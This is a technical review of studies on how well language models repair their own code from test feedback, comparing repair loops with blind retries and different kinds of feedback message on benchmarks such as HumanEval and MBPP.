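Earlier studies had found that small models gained little from repair unless they were specially trained for it. Arimbur tested whether this still held for models released in 2024 and 2025, using all 164 HumanEval problems and a cleaned-up set of 257 MBPP problems. The first prompt contained the function's signature (its name and arguments), a description, and an instruction to return only code. Each model then had up to four attempts to repair its code, at temperature zero.

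| Model | HumanEval, first → final | MBPP, first → final |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 → 76.8 (+9.8) | 55.6 → 71.6 (+16.0) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 → 93.3 (+10.4) | 67.7 → 90.7 (+23.0) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6 → 89.6 (+14.0) | 65.4 → 83.3 (+17.9) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2 → 93.9 (+6.7) | 72.0 → 92.6 (+20.6) |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8 → 92.7 (+4.9) | 70.8 → 88.3 (+17.5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6 → 96.3 (+9.8) | 63.8 → 93.8 (+30.0) |
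| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2 → 90.2 (+17.1) | 66.5 → 92.2 (+25.7) |

Every model improved on both benchmarks, including the smallest, which has 8 billion parameters. That small model and Gemini 2.5 Flash have the same repair gain on HumanEval, but they got there differently:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval | 67.1 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 76.2 | 76.8 |
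| Gemini 2.5 Flash, HumanEval | 86.6 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 96.3 | 96.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MBPP | 55.6 | 66.9 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 71.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, MBPP | 63.8 | 86.8 | 91.8 | 93.4 | 93.8 |

Flash and Llama each repaired 16 HumanEval problems, but Flash was much better at repairing its own code. It repaired 73% of the 22 problems it had failed at first, while Llama repaired 30% of its 54. Flash made 15 of its 16 repairs on the first try.

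For all seven models, the first two repairs brought 76 to 95% of the total gain. *Is Three the Magic Number?*, by Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), allowed up to ten repairs and likewise found that the first three or four brought most of the gain. It tested three newer or cheaper models in existing tools for writing code, writing tests and translating code between languages.

Part of this flattening may come from the design of Arimbur's loop. Each repair prompt contains only the latest program and its error. If the model returns the same wrong program, the next prompt is identical, and at temperature zero the model should give the same answer again, wasting the remaining rounds. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study of GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, found that the model had produced the same wrong program for ten attempts in about 38% of runs that never recovered, or 49%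 if the prompt included the full history. A flat curve therefore doesn't prove that the model can't solve the remaining problems.

### Which errors the models repaired

On HumanEval, most first-round failures were wrong outputs, which Python reports as assertion errors. The models eventually repaired about 45% of these, compared with about 66% of syntax errors and 77% of name errors, where the program uses an undefined name.

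We would expect this order if the content of the message matters. A name error identifies the missing name. When a test fails, Python's standard error message quotes the failing line, for example `assert f(3) == 5`, but doesn't give the value the function returned, so the model has to work out both what its program did and why.

HumanEval problem 145, which none of the seven models solved, shows how little an expected answer can explain. It asks for a list of integers sorted by the sum of their digits, and gives an example in which

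[1, 11, −1, −11, −12] becomes [−1, −11, 1, −12, 11].

The description doesn't define the digit sum of a negative number. The example works if the minus sign applies only to the first digit, so that −11 counts as −1 + 1 = 0 and −12 as −1 + 2 = 1. A model that ignores the sign, or applies it to the whole sum, gets a different order. An error message with another expected list provides a second example of the rule, but not the rule itself.

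The error messages don't account for all of the difference in repair rates. Name errors may occur in easier problems, or a fresh attempt might avoid them even without the message. Arimbur mentions that Llama 3.3 70B's code for HumanEval problem 38 crashed with a name error, which the model fixed in one repair. That problem asks for a function that decodes text, but its tests also call an encoding function supplied in the prompt. A reply with only the decoding function would crash with a name error even if the decoding were correct. The model may have fixed the error by copying the encoding function back in.

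In the Self-Debugging experiments, wrong outputs made up 69% of the MBPP failures that GPT-4 repaired, and runtime errors made up the rest. A common kind of failure can account for most repairs even if it is relatively hard to fix, so name errors can have a high repair rate without making up most of the repairs.

### Asking for reasoning before the repair

Arimbur also compared three repair prompts on HumanEval, with up to two repairs. The first contained just the error message and a request for a corrected function. The second asked the model to explain the bug in one or two sentences before fixing it. The third used chain of thought, meaning that the model reasons in steps before it answers: what the error shows, what caused it and how to fix it. The repair gains were:

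| Model | Error message only | Short explanation | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +9.8 | +10.4 | +11.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +6.7 | +11.0 | +12.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | +3.7 | +6.1 | +7.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | not completed | +9.1 | +10.4 |

Chain of thought scored highest for every model. Its advantage over the plain error message was largest for Llama 3.3 70B, at 5.5 percentage points, or nine problems.

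The exact size of that advantage is uncertain, so the consistent order across models is better evidence than any single figure. The repair prompt can't affect the first attempt, yet the 70B model's first scores in the three runs were 84.1%, 82.9% and 81.1%, so the online service evidently wasn't fully repeatable even at temperature zero. With the same plain prompt, the 70B model reached 90.9% after two repairs in the main experiment but 87.8% in the prompt comparison. Against that higher score, the advantage of chain of thought shrinks to about four points.

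The comparison also doesn't show whether the reasoning has to be about an error. The first prompt forbade explanations, so the chain-of-thought repair prompt was the first to ask the model to reason before writing code. Some of the extra gain might have appeared in round one if the first prompt had made the same request, but Arimbur didn't test this.

### What the first MBPP prompt left out

All seven models initially scored lower on MBPP than on HumanEval, although MBPP's problems tend to be shorter. Repair then improved their scores more on MBPP. Arimbur suggests that the lower first scores left more room to improve and that errors in short problems are easier to diagnose. Another likely reason is that the first prompt lacked information that MBPP normally supplies.

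MBPP descriptions are often vague, and the tests fill in the details. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), the paper that introduced MBPP, gives the example of a function "to count the most common words in a dictionary". Its tests require the four most common words, in descending order of frequency, but the description doesn't specify four. Arimbur's first prompt included no tests, so the first error message could reveal such a requirement. In that case the repair makes up for an incomplete description more than it fixes a programming mistake. This could explain why the models repaired about 63% of wrong outputs on MBPP but only 45% on HumanEval, where many descriptions include examples.

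Kiecker and colleagues ran the same repair tool on MBPP with and without tests in the first prompt. The first repair increased the number of solved tasks by an average of 4.6% with the tests and 871% without them. (Both are relative increases, so a rise from 10 solved tasks to 20 would count as 100%.) An average increase of 871% is possible only if at least one of the three models had solved at most about a tenth of the tasks on its first attempt without the tests. The models may not even have known what to call the function, since MBPP's descriptions don't give its name. Arimbur's prompts included the signature, so leaving out the tests should have inflated the gain from repair much less there, but it still inflated it.

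The model developer's own scores point the same way. Meta's *llama-3.3-70b-instruct* model card gives these results for single attempts, although its MBPP problems are a different selection from Arimbur's:

| | Meta, one attempt | Arimbur, first attempt | Arimbur, after one repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval | 72.6 | 67.1 | 73.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, HumanEval | 88.4 | 82.9 | 89.6 |
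| Llama 3.1 8B, MBPP | 72.8 | 55.6 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MBPP | 87.6 | 67.7 | 86.4 |

In three of the four rows, the first repair raises the model's score to roughly what Meta reports without any repair. In the fourth, it closes about two thirds of the gap. Prompts are only one possible cause of the gap. Arimbur used a free online service and didn't verify that it ran the models in their original form, so a compressed version may have lowered some scores.

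### Repairs to the test set-up

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the largest HumanEval gain in the study, 17.1 points, mainly because it started at 73.2%, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash started at 86.6%. Arimbur attributes Pro's low start partly to its reasoning text, which the extraction script sometimes mishandled, so some of Pro's repairs probably fixed only extraction errors. Pro finished at 90.2%, which would have been a gain of 3.6 points if it had started at Flash's score.

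Arimbur doesn't count Pro's extraction failures, but a side experiment with Qwen3 shows how much they can matter. The main experiment had Qwen3's reasoning mode switched off. With it on, reasoning text got into the extracted code and caused syntax errors:

| Qwen3 32B on HumanEval | First attempt | Final | Repair gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 87.8 | 92.7 | +4.9 |
| Reasoning on | 75.0 | 89.0 | +14.0 |

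The repair gain almost tripled, but the final score fell. With reasoning on, 18 problems remained unsolved, and Arimbur attributes 18 failures to extraction or to errors in the online service, so none of the remaining failures was clearly a programming mistake.

A trial on 50 contest problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench raises the same suspicion. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none on the first attempt and eight after repair, while the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B solved five on the first attempt. Unlike HumanEval functions, contest programs have to read input and print output in a set format, and Arimbur gives this requirement as one reason Flash initially solved none. The error messages probably helped Flash with the format as well as the algorithms.

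### Feedback from the scoring tests

The leak from scoring tests into feedback, described earlier, is a particular concern on MBPP. Most MBPP problems have three tests, and Python stops at the first failed assertion. If each error message reveals one expected answer, three repairs can reveal all three, and Arimbur allowed four repairs. Arimbur didn't check the repaired programs on further tests, so the number that passed only because of the leak is unknown.

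Self-Debugging gives some idea of the gain without the leak. Two of its three MBPP tests were hidden, and the model saw the third from the start, so the loop couldn't reveal the hidden answers or give the model an example it lacked. The largest gain was 9.4 points, compared with 16 to 30 in Arimbur's experiment. The models and problem sets also differ, so the gap can't all be attributed to the tests.

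### Little left to repair

Both benchmarks are now too easy to separate the best models. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, reports that frontier models score 95% or higher on each, and that most of the remaining errors come from faults in the data. On HumanEval, a first-attempt score of 95% leaves about eight problems for a repair loop. Some will resemble problem 145, which is hard because the model must guess an unstated rule. Models may also have seen the problems and their solutions in training, which would raise first-attempt scores and leave an unrepresentative set of failures.

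Near that ceiling, revising code can also make it worse. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes a loop that returned warnings from code-quality tools. The loop lowered one strong model's score on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, by 9.94 points, even though a revision had to pass the public tests. No technique had a clear effect on correctness on problems from programming contests held after the models' training data ended, so the loss may be specific to HumanEval+. Arimbur's loop stopped at the first program that passed, so its scores couldn't fall this way.

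Feedback may also help mostly on problems that the model could have solved anyway. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* drew several first attempts at each task and then tried to repair the failed ones. A failed attempt was 36 times as likely to be repaired if another first attempt at the same task had passed. A retry without feedback could also succeed on those tasks. Arimbur compared repair with five independent attempts on HumanEval, and repair did better for two of the four models, equally well for one, and worse for Llama 3.1 8B.

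## Repair compared with blind retries

Arimbur's repair loop improved every model, but discarding each failed program and prompting the model again might have done so too. Most early papers compared repair only with a single attempt. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) instead gave repair and independent attempts the same budget, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the smaller open model Code Llama.

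### Equal budgets

Their method builds a repair tree for each task. The model first writes several drafts independently. For each draft that fails, it writes one or more repairs, each with a short explanation of the error. With n drafts and r repairs per draft, the tree contains up to

k = n + n × r

programs, so the matching baseline is pass@k. Ten drafts with one repair each compete with 20 independent attempts. Both sides sample at temperature 0.8.

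The tasks came from HumanEval and APPS, a larger collection of Python problems ranging from introductory exercises to programming contests. On 300 APPS problems, GPT-4 succeeded 1.05 times as often with ten drafts and one repair of each as with 20 independent attempts. With two drafts and ten repairs of each, the ratio fell to 0.97. The best setting beat independent attempts by 8%. GPT-3.5 gained very little, and only with many drafts.

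Repair needs a nearly correct draft to start from, and generating more drafts improves the chance of getting one. Most repair loops instead generate one draft and use the rest of the budget to repair it.

The formula counts programs but not the text of the explanations, so it favours repair. Olausson and colleagues also compared the two methods by counting all generated text, and the overall pattern stayed the same.

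They suspected that the weak point was the explanation, since the models often misread their own errors. When a stronger model wrote the explanations, Code Llama and GPT-3.5 did better than with their own explanations, and better than with independent attempts. For GPT-4 the researchers turned to people. Sixteen programmers explained 40 of its failed programs, with two explanations per program, and GPT-4 wrote 25 repairs from each. These are the shares of correct repairs in percent:

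| Explanation by | Introductory | Interview | Competition | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42.6 | 19.3 | 3.7 | 33.3 |
| Programmers | 62.2 | 45.7 | 14.7 | 52.6 |

GPT-4's explanations were obviously wrong in 32 of 80 cases, compared with seven for the programmers' explanations. Both were explaining the same failed programs for the same tasks, so a good part of GPT-4's weakness at repair in 2023 was in diagnosing the errors.

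*What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (Zheng, Decugis and colleagues, 2024) reports an equal-budget comparison on 165 contest problems. Each model had three attempts and one submission, with or without prompts that asked it to reason first.

| | Independent | With feedback | Independent, reasoning | With feedback, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 23.1 | 29.0 | 31.5 |
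| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.3 | 29.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32.9 | 35.4 | 31.8 | 40.1 |

Feedback scored higher than independent attempts for all three models when the reasoning prompts were included, but only for the two Llama models, not GPT-4o, when they were left out. The independent attempts used a temperature of only 0.2, which makes them more alike and probably lowered their scores.

### Verma's four kinds of retry

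These experiments compare repair as a whole with independent attempts. Verma took the repair prompt apart. The models were three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the tasks were the 378 problems of MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests. Each model made one greedy first attempt. For every failed task it then had up to eight retries under each of four conditions:

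- **Blind retry:** the original prompt and nothing else.
- **Bare notice:** the original prompt, the failed program and a statement that it was incorrect.
- **Test output:** the same, plus the failing input, the expected value and the actual value.
- **Reflection:** the same as test output, plus an instruction to diagnose the failure in prose before rewriting.

Comparing the bare notice with a blind retry measures the effect of seeing the failed program, and comparing it with the test output measures the effect of the information in the error report. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with the number of generated tokens (word fragments) in brackets.

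| Model | First attempt | Blind retry | Bare notice | Test output | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6 | 74.9 (63k) | 68.8 (90k) | 68.8 (129k) | 68.8 (345k) |
| 3B | 59.8 | 77.8 (76k) | 70.9 (89k) | 73.5 (84k) | 74.3 (284k) |
| 7B | 70.9 | 82.0 (49k) | 80.2 (59k) | 81.0 (55k) | 82.8 (122k) |

For the smallest model, blind retries solve more tasks than repair with test output. A single attempt solves 214 tasks. Repair raises that to 260, a gain of 12.2 points, and blind retries raise it to 283.

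The harm came from including the failed program, which lowered the score by 6.1 points at 1.5B (p = 0.006) and 6.9 points at 3B (p < 0.001) when added with only a bare notice. At 7B the drop was smaller and not statistically significant. Adding the test output then did not raise the score at 1.5B, and raised it by 2.6 points at 3B and 0.8 points at 7B. None of these differences is statistically significant, but a small benefit remains possible, since 2.6 points is ten tasks. At 7B, reflection solved three more tasks than blind retries, a difference also within chance, and used 2.5 times as many tokens.

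Because Verma's feedback came from the scoring tests, any leaked answers would have helped the conditions that lost, which makes the result more convincing.

Blind retries also generated the least text of any condition at every size, partly because they succeeded and stopped sooner. The gap would be wider if the count included the text that the model read. Blind retries still need an executor to detect success and stop the loop.

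### Anchoring

Verma had predicted that models shown their failed program would anchor on it, making small edits to it. To check this, Verma scored each attempt's similarity to the previous one from 0 to 1, based on how much text the two programs shared. Showing the failed program raised the average score by 0.30 to 0.38 and increased the share of almost identical retries (scores above 0.95) from 2–14% to 33–68%.

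Such a retry can still succeed, as the one-character Self-Debugging repair did, but not when the whole approach is wrong, as in the domino example.

Earlier work had found an extreme form of this, in which models returned the failed program unchanged. In *CYCLE*, Ding, Min and colleagues (2024) gave two small models their failed HumanEval programs together with the test results. CodeGen returned an exact copy in 42.2% of cases and StarCoder in 64.8%. Models trained to repair code also learned to copy, so the researchers masked parts of the failed program during training. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, successive programs became more alike as the feedback became more detailed, and simple feedback worked best for most models.

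In Verma's experiment, reflection cut the share of near-identical retries by about a third. At 3B and 7B, it performed best of the three conditions that included the failed program in the prompt. At 1.5B all three tied, even though reflection had made retries less similar to the failed program there too, so the similarity score doesn't fully predict success.

Long prompts could also distract small models, whatever the prompts contain. To test this, Verma added two solved examples from other tasks to the prompt. The scores changed by at most 2.4 points in either direction, and no change was significant. Verma concludes that the model's own failed program causes the harm. However, the scores without examples equal the first-attempt scores, so the test seems to cover single attempts, while the 6.1-point penalty built up over eight retries. This difference weakens the evidence a little.

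### Which models pay the penalty

Verma repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder, a model family from another company, and with an uncompressed version of the smallest Qwen model. The main runs used compressed models that fit on a home graphics card. The penalty appeared in both repeat experiments. The table shows how many points lower the bare notice scored than blind retries. The last column, calculated from Verma's figures, divides that difference by the share of tasks that the model failed at first.

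| Model | First attempt | Penalty in points | Penalty as % of first failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 20.1 | 13.8 | 17 |
| Qwen 1.5B, uncompressed | 56.1 | 7.9 | 18 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 56.6 | 6.1 | 14 |
| Qwen 3B | 59.8 | 6.9 | 17 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 60.8 | 4.5 | 11 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.9 | 1.9 | 7 |

Models with better first attempts had smaller penalties, with a correlation of 0.96. Verma attributes this to anchoring, which does less harm when the first program is better. The results for Qwen 3B and DeepSeek 6.7B support this, since the two models have different makers but similar first scores and fairly similar penalties.

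Part of the correlation is arithmetic, because a model that fails 80% of its tasks has far more tasks on which to incur the penalty than one that fails 29%. As a share of first failures, the penalty stays between 14% and 18% for the four weakest entries and falls only for the two strongest. The claim that anchoring itself becomes less harmful therefore rests mainly on two models. A straight line through all six points would put the penalty at zero at a first-attempt score of about 85%, but six points are too few to make that estimate reliable.

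### A second placebo experiment

İşcan ran a similar experiment with three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the test results did matter. It covered 290 model-task pairs on which eight earlier independent attempts had all failed. Each condition allowed four new attempts, and a solution also had to pass hidden tests.

| Added to the original prompt | Solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
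| Nothing (blind retry) | 26 |
| Failed program and up to six failed tests | 26 |
| Up to six failed tests, without the program | 15 |
| Failed program and generic advice | 11 |
| Failed program | 8 |

The generic advice serves as a placebo. It has as many bullet points as the list of failed tests but no facts about the task. Real test results beat it by 15 tasks (p = 0.004), whereas Verma found no clear difference. The results may differ because İşcan's prompts could include several failed tests and always showed the best program so far. The advantage may also be unreliable, since it reversed in a separate sample of 60 pairings.

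Even so, the full repair prompt did only as well as blind retries, because the test results just offset the harm from including the failed program. The choice of tasks should have favoured repair, since İşcan kept only those on which eight independent attempts had already failed. Every prompt containing a failed program also asked for a "corrected, different solution", but this did not eliminate the harm.

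One remedy is to keep the feedback and leave out the failed program. In İşcan's experiment, this solved 15 tasks, fewer than a blind retry. But in Aphale and Singh's robot simulations, short instructions chosen by the type of failure, without the failed program, led to success after 85.3% of initial failures, compared with 68.3% for blind retries and 21.4% when the prompt showed the program and asked for an edit. Instructions taken from other failures worked just as well, however, so the instructions probably served as general advice about the task.

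### Arimbur's comparison

Arimbur judged repair more favourably. The table compares five rounds of repair with pass@5 on HumanEval. Its last column is an estimate, explained below.

| Model | Repair | Pass@5 | Tokens, repair | Tokens, pass@5 | Tokens, blind retries that stop at success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8 | 79.9 | 195k | 219k | about 101k |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6 | 86.0 | 155k | 255k | about 101k |
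| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3 | 90.9 | 112k | 231k | about 78k |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7 | 92.7 | 102k | 223k | about 66k |

Repair solved six more problems than pass@5 with Scout and four more with the 70B model, but five fewer with the 8B model. It also used fewer tokens every time. Arimbur concludes that error messages become more valuable than fresh attempts as models improve.

The token comparison is misleading because the repair loop stopped when a program passed, while all five independent attempts seem to have been run on every problem, even when the first was correct. The 70B model's token total is consistent with that, since 231,000 tokens over 820 attempts is about 282 each, a plausible length for a short problem and its solution.

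Blind retries in practice would stop at the first success, as Verma's did. For the 70B model, if they solved 136 problems on the first try, as the repair loop did, and used all five attempts on each of the other 28, they would take 136 + 28 × 5 = 276 attempts, or about 78,000 tokens. The repair loop used 112,000. The estimate is rough, since hard problems may need longer programs, but it reverses which method uses fewer tokens for all four models.

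The scores are harder to dismiss. Several differences between the two experiments could explain why Arimbur found an advantage for repair and Verma didn't.

Model ability is the most likely explanation. Arimbur's three larger models solved 76 to 88% of HumanEval on the first attempt, and Verma's best model solved 71% of MBPP+. The benchmarks differ, but in both experiments blind retries beat repair with the weakest models, and the gap closed as models improved.

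The decoding settings also differed. Verma sampled all retries at temperature 0.8, while Arimbur repaired at temperature zero and drew the independent attempts at 0.8. Greedy decoding could have hurt the repair loop, because it can keep producing the same wrong answer, or helped it, because the first attempt had no random sampling errors. Arimbur acknowledges this and suggests repeating the comparison with repairs sampled at a higher temperature.

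The number of attempts probably matters less. Verma allowed nine and Arimbur five, but blind retries led throughout Verma's runs on the two smaller models. Chance may matter more, because repair's largest lead in Arimbur's results is six problems out of 164, from a single run.

For weak models, both experiments favour blind retries. For stronger models, repair may solve a few more problems, but it probably uses more tokens.

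### When to start afresh

A loop can also combine the two methods by repairing for a while and then discarding everything. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, propose a formula for when to do this. They assume that the effectiveness of each attempt falls exponentially,

E(t) = E₀ e^(−λt),

where t is the number of repairs so far, E₀ is the share of tasks solved on the first attempt, and λ is the rate of decay. They run a model on HumanEval, measure how much each attempt contributes, and fit λ to the results. The number of repairs after which effectiveness has fallen by θ percent is then

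t = ln(100 / (100 − θ)) / λ,

rounded up. Llama 3.1 8B has a λ of 1.11. For a 50% fall this gives ln 2 / 1.11 = 0.62, so the fresh start comes after one repair. For an 80% fall it gives 1.45, so it comes after two. Codestral 22B, with a λ of 0.34, gets three and five repairs.

At that point the loop clears the conversation and returns to the original problem. The total stays at six attempts. These are some of the scores, with averages calculated over all nine models:

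| Model | Repair only | Fresh start after a 50% fall | Fresh start after an 80% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 84.1 | 92.1 | 90.2 |
| Mistral Instruct | 54.3 | 62.8 | 57.3 |
| Codestral 22B | 89.0 | 88.4 | 91.5 |
| Phi-4 14B | 93.3 | 93.9 | 96.3 |
| Average of nine | 81.2 | 85.2 | 84.7 |

Fresh starts used no extra attempts and helped most models, by almost ten points for Llama 3.1 8B. At the 50% setting, Codestral and one other model each solved one fewer problem. Models with lower scores gained the most, as anchoring would predict. But Adnan and Kuhn didn't test six blind retries, so a fresh start on every attempt might have worked even better. They also didn't compare their formula with a fixed rule, such as always restarting after two repairs.

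They describe the decay as models losing 60 to 80% of their debugging capability within two or three attempts, but success rates could fall this way without any loss of capability. Suppose a model retries blindly on a benchmark where it has a 90% chance of solving each task in one half and a 10% chance of solving each task in the other. On average, it solves 50% of the tasks on the first attempt, 18% of the remaining ones on the second and 11% on the third. The rate falls because the model solves most of the easy tasks early, so the remaining tasks are mostly hard.

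The decay rate may also depend more on the repair loop than on the model. Kiecker and colleagues found that different models had similarly shaped decay curves within the same repair tool, but the curves differed between tools.

Other methods decide at every step whether to repair or start again, and which program to repair. *Make Every Expansion Count* (2026) describes REx, which uses Thompson sampling. REx gives each program a probability distribution for how promising it is, informed by the share of tests it passes. It then draws a random number from each distribution and works on the program with the highest draw. Promising programs therefore get most of the attempts, but uncertain ones still get some.

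*Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) adds a more direct trigger. If the same error keeps recurring along a chain of repairs, the agent goes back to where that error first appeared and uses Thompson sampling to choose another branch.

On large software projects, a complete restart repeats a lot of work, because an agent may read many files before it changes anything. *PAUSE* (2026) tests a partial restart on 223 failed runs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs in Python projects. The agent returns to the point just before its first source code edit, so it keeps what it has read and drops the failed changes. GPT-5.6 Sol supplies a plan, and the agent continues with the rest of its budget. This solved 79 of the 223 tasks. Giving the same plans to a fresh agent with a full budget solved 81, but took twice as many model calls and 22% more tokens. Continuing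 from the same point without a plan solved nine.

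## What the feedback message contains

The message after a failed test can range from a single word to a record of every value the program computed. In the placebo experiments with small models, including test results at best offset the harm of showing the model its failed program. Newer and larger models gain much more from test results, partly because the results reveal what the tests require.

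### A bare verdict or the failed tests

Yen and colleagues compared feedback messages in October 2026 on two sets of short Python tasks, MBPP Pro and HumanEval Pro. These extend the older benchmarks by asking for a simple function and then a harder one that builds on it. Four models worked on 45 MBPP Pro and 40 HumanEval Pro tasks, with up to five attempts per task. The original prompt contained no tests. In the feedback conditions, later prompts also included every earlier attempt and its message. The bare verdict was:

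`Your previous solution failed the hidden tests. Please revise the code.`

The detailed message included up to two failed tests, usually with the function call, expected output and actual output. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

| Model and benchmark | Independent attempts | Bare verdict | Failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, MBPP Pro | 63.7 | 80.7 | 98.5 |
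| DeepSeek V3.2, MBPP Pro | 59.3 | 58.5 | 77.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, MBPP Pro | 52.6 | 62.2 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash, MBPP Pro | 45.2 | 48.1 | 67.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6, HumanEval Pro | 35.8 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, HumanEval Pro | 34.2 | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, HumanEval Pro | 25.0 | 33.3 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash, HumanEval Pro | 32.5 | 32.5 | 45.8 |

Telling the model only whether its code passed raised Sonnet's scores by 17 and 26 points over independent attempts, but changed DeepSeek's and Qwen's by at most 3.3 points. Showing the failed tests raised every model's scores by at least 13 points. It also widened the gap between the best and worst model on HumanEval Pro, from 10.8 points with independent attempts to 51.7. Gemini had the lowest score without feedback and the second highest with it.

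Yen and colleagues simulated choosing one of the four models for a repair loop after a trial on ten HumanEval Pro tasks. When they chose by pass@5, the chosen model solved 70.8% of other tasks in the loop, compared with 96.8% when they chose by results from a three-attempt loop with failed tests as feedback. The loop trial also cost about a fifth less.

Yen and colleagues attribute Sonnet's gain from the bare verdict to its ability to work out why its code failed. Ambiguous tasks may also contribute. If a description allows two readings, independent attempts will tend to use the likelier one every time, but a model told that its code failed may try the other. Many of the HumanEval Pro tasks were probably hard to interpret and easy to program, since Sonnet solved only 36% of them in five independent attempts but nearly all of them after seeing failed tests. Yen and colleagues had already removed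 15 of the original 100 tasks because the tests called a function that the prompt never named, and they warn that other defects may remain.

They also asked whether the models that gain from extra attempts are the ones that gain from feedback. Across 26 pairings of model and benchmark, all on non-coding tasks such as following complex instructions and answering medical questions, the two gains were almost uncorrelated (−0.08). The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from −0.47 to +0.31. In 11 of the pairings, independent attempts after the first added nothing, which leaves little variation to compare with the gains from feedback.

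### How revisions fail

In the coding runs, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revised attempts and 6% of DeepSeek's were exact copies of the previous attempt. Sonnet and Gemini never resubmitted the same program.

Models can also ignore a message that contains the answer. One HumanEval Pro task asks for a function that checks whether an account balance ever falls below zero, and another that does this for several accounts. The prompt mistakenly calls both functions `below_zero`, while the tests call the second one `any_account_below_zero`. (This is one of the 15 tasks that Yen and colleagues left out of the scores.) After the first failure, both Sonnet and Qwen received this call as the failed test:

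`any_account_below_zero([[1, 2, 3], [4, 5, 6]])`

Sonnet renamed its function and passed. Qwen resubmitted its first program on its second, third and fifth attempts. On its fourth, it described the mismatch as a copy-paste error in the prompt but kept the old function name.

Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 classify 842 revisions to measure how often models act on feedback. It classified 44% as addressing all of the feedback, 34% as addressing some of it and 22% as addressing none. At most a third of these revisions came from coding tasks.

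A revision can address all of the feedback and still fail because it breaks something that worked before. This was more common in the non-coding tasks, where an answer may have to meet many criteria at once. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to review a podcast while meeting 18 requirements. Its first attempt failed requirements 4, 8, 11 and 16. The fourth attempt failed only requirement 4, and the fifth met that requirement but failed requirement 11 again.

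Summarizing the earlier attempts instead of including them in full changed the coding scores by less than two points, but lowered scores on three of the non-coding benchmarks by 6 to 14 points.

### Advice written by another model

A loop can also ask a language model to critique the failed attempt. Yen and colleagues tested this only on non-coding tasks. On 30 tasks that required specialised knowledge, they measured what share of the grading criteria missed by each model's first attempt were met by its best later attempt. The share was 36.5% with independent attempts and 34.4% with feedback that gave only a verdict. Critiques made almost no difference (36.8%) when the model writing them hadn't seen the grading criteria, but raised the share to 73.8% when it had.

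Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeedbackEval*, found a similar pattern in code. They gave five models the same 572 faulty Python functions with six different messages. Some of the faults were real bugs, and the others came from altering correct code or from a model's failed solutions. Each model had one chance to repair each function. Because the faulty program was the same under every message, differences in the scores should come from the message. These are the average success rates in the revised version of the study, in percent:

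| Message | Repaired |
|---|---|
| Failed tests, code warnings, short notice and informed critique together | 63.6 |
| Critique by a model that has seen the correct solution | 62.9 |
| Failed tests | 57.9 |
| Short notice that the code is wrong | 53.1 |
| Warnings from a tool that checks code without running it | 49.2 |
| Critique by a model that hasn't seen the solution | 48.8 |

The last two messages contain more text than the short notice but led to fewer repairs, apparently because they directed the models to the wrong problems. One function in the benchmark failed because a call had too many arguments. The failed test's error trace identified the mismatch, and the model fixed it. The code checker warned about unused arguments, and the resulting repair left the bad call in place. The critique written without the solution suggested several other changes, which led to a more complicated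 program with the same fault. The critique written with the solution available led to a working repair, but a real repair loop wouldn't have the solution.

Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues repeated part of the study in September 2026 (*Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*), using the 394 tasks from the study's first version.

| Model and message | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, failed tests | 65.0 | 66.6 |
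| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, short notice | 63.5 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o, failed tests | 61.7 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4o, short notice | 58.2 | 57.5 |

The ranking held up, but failed tests beat the short notice by only 1.5 to 4.1 points, whereas in Seq@K they beat the bare verdict by 13 to 56 points. One likely reason for the difference is that the faults were of different kinds. A model can often find a reversed comparison by reading the code and its description, so a notice that something is wrong may be enough, but it can't find a requirement that way if the requirement appears only in the tests.

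Dai and colleagues also ran three rounds of repair. On CoderEval, the part of their benchmark drawn from real projects, feedback containing failed tests beat the short notice by about 5 points after one round and about 9 after three.

Lalonde and colleagues then repeated the comparison on 50 Java programs with logical errors and found no significant difference between failed tests and the short notice. The format of the Java tests may explain this. They used `assertTrue` statements, which fail when a condition is false but don't normally report the expected or actual value, so the feedback probably showed little more than that a test had failed.

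### Counterexamples

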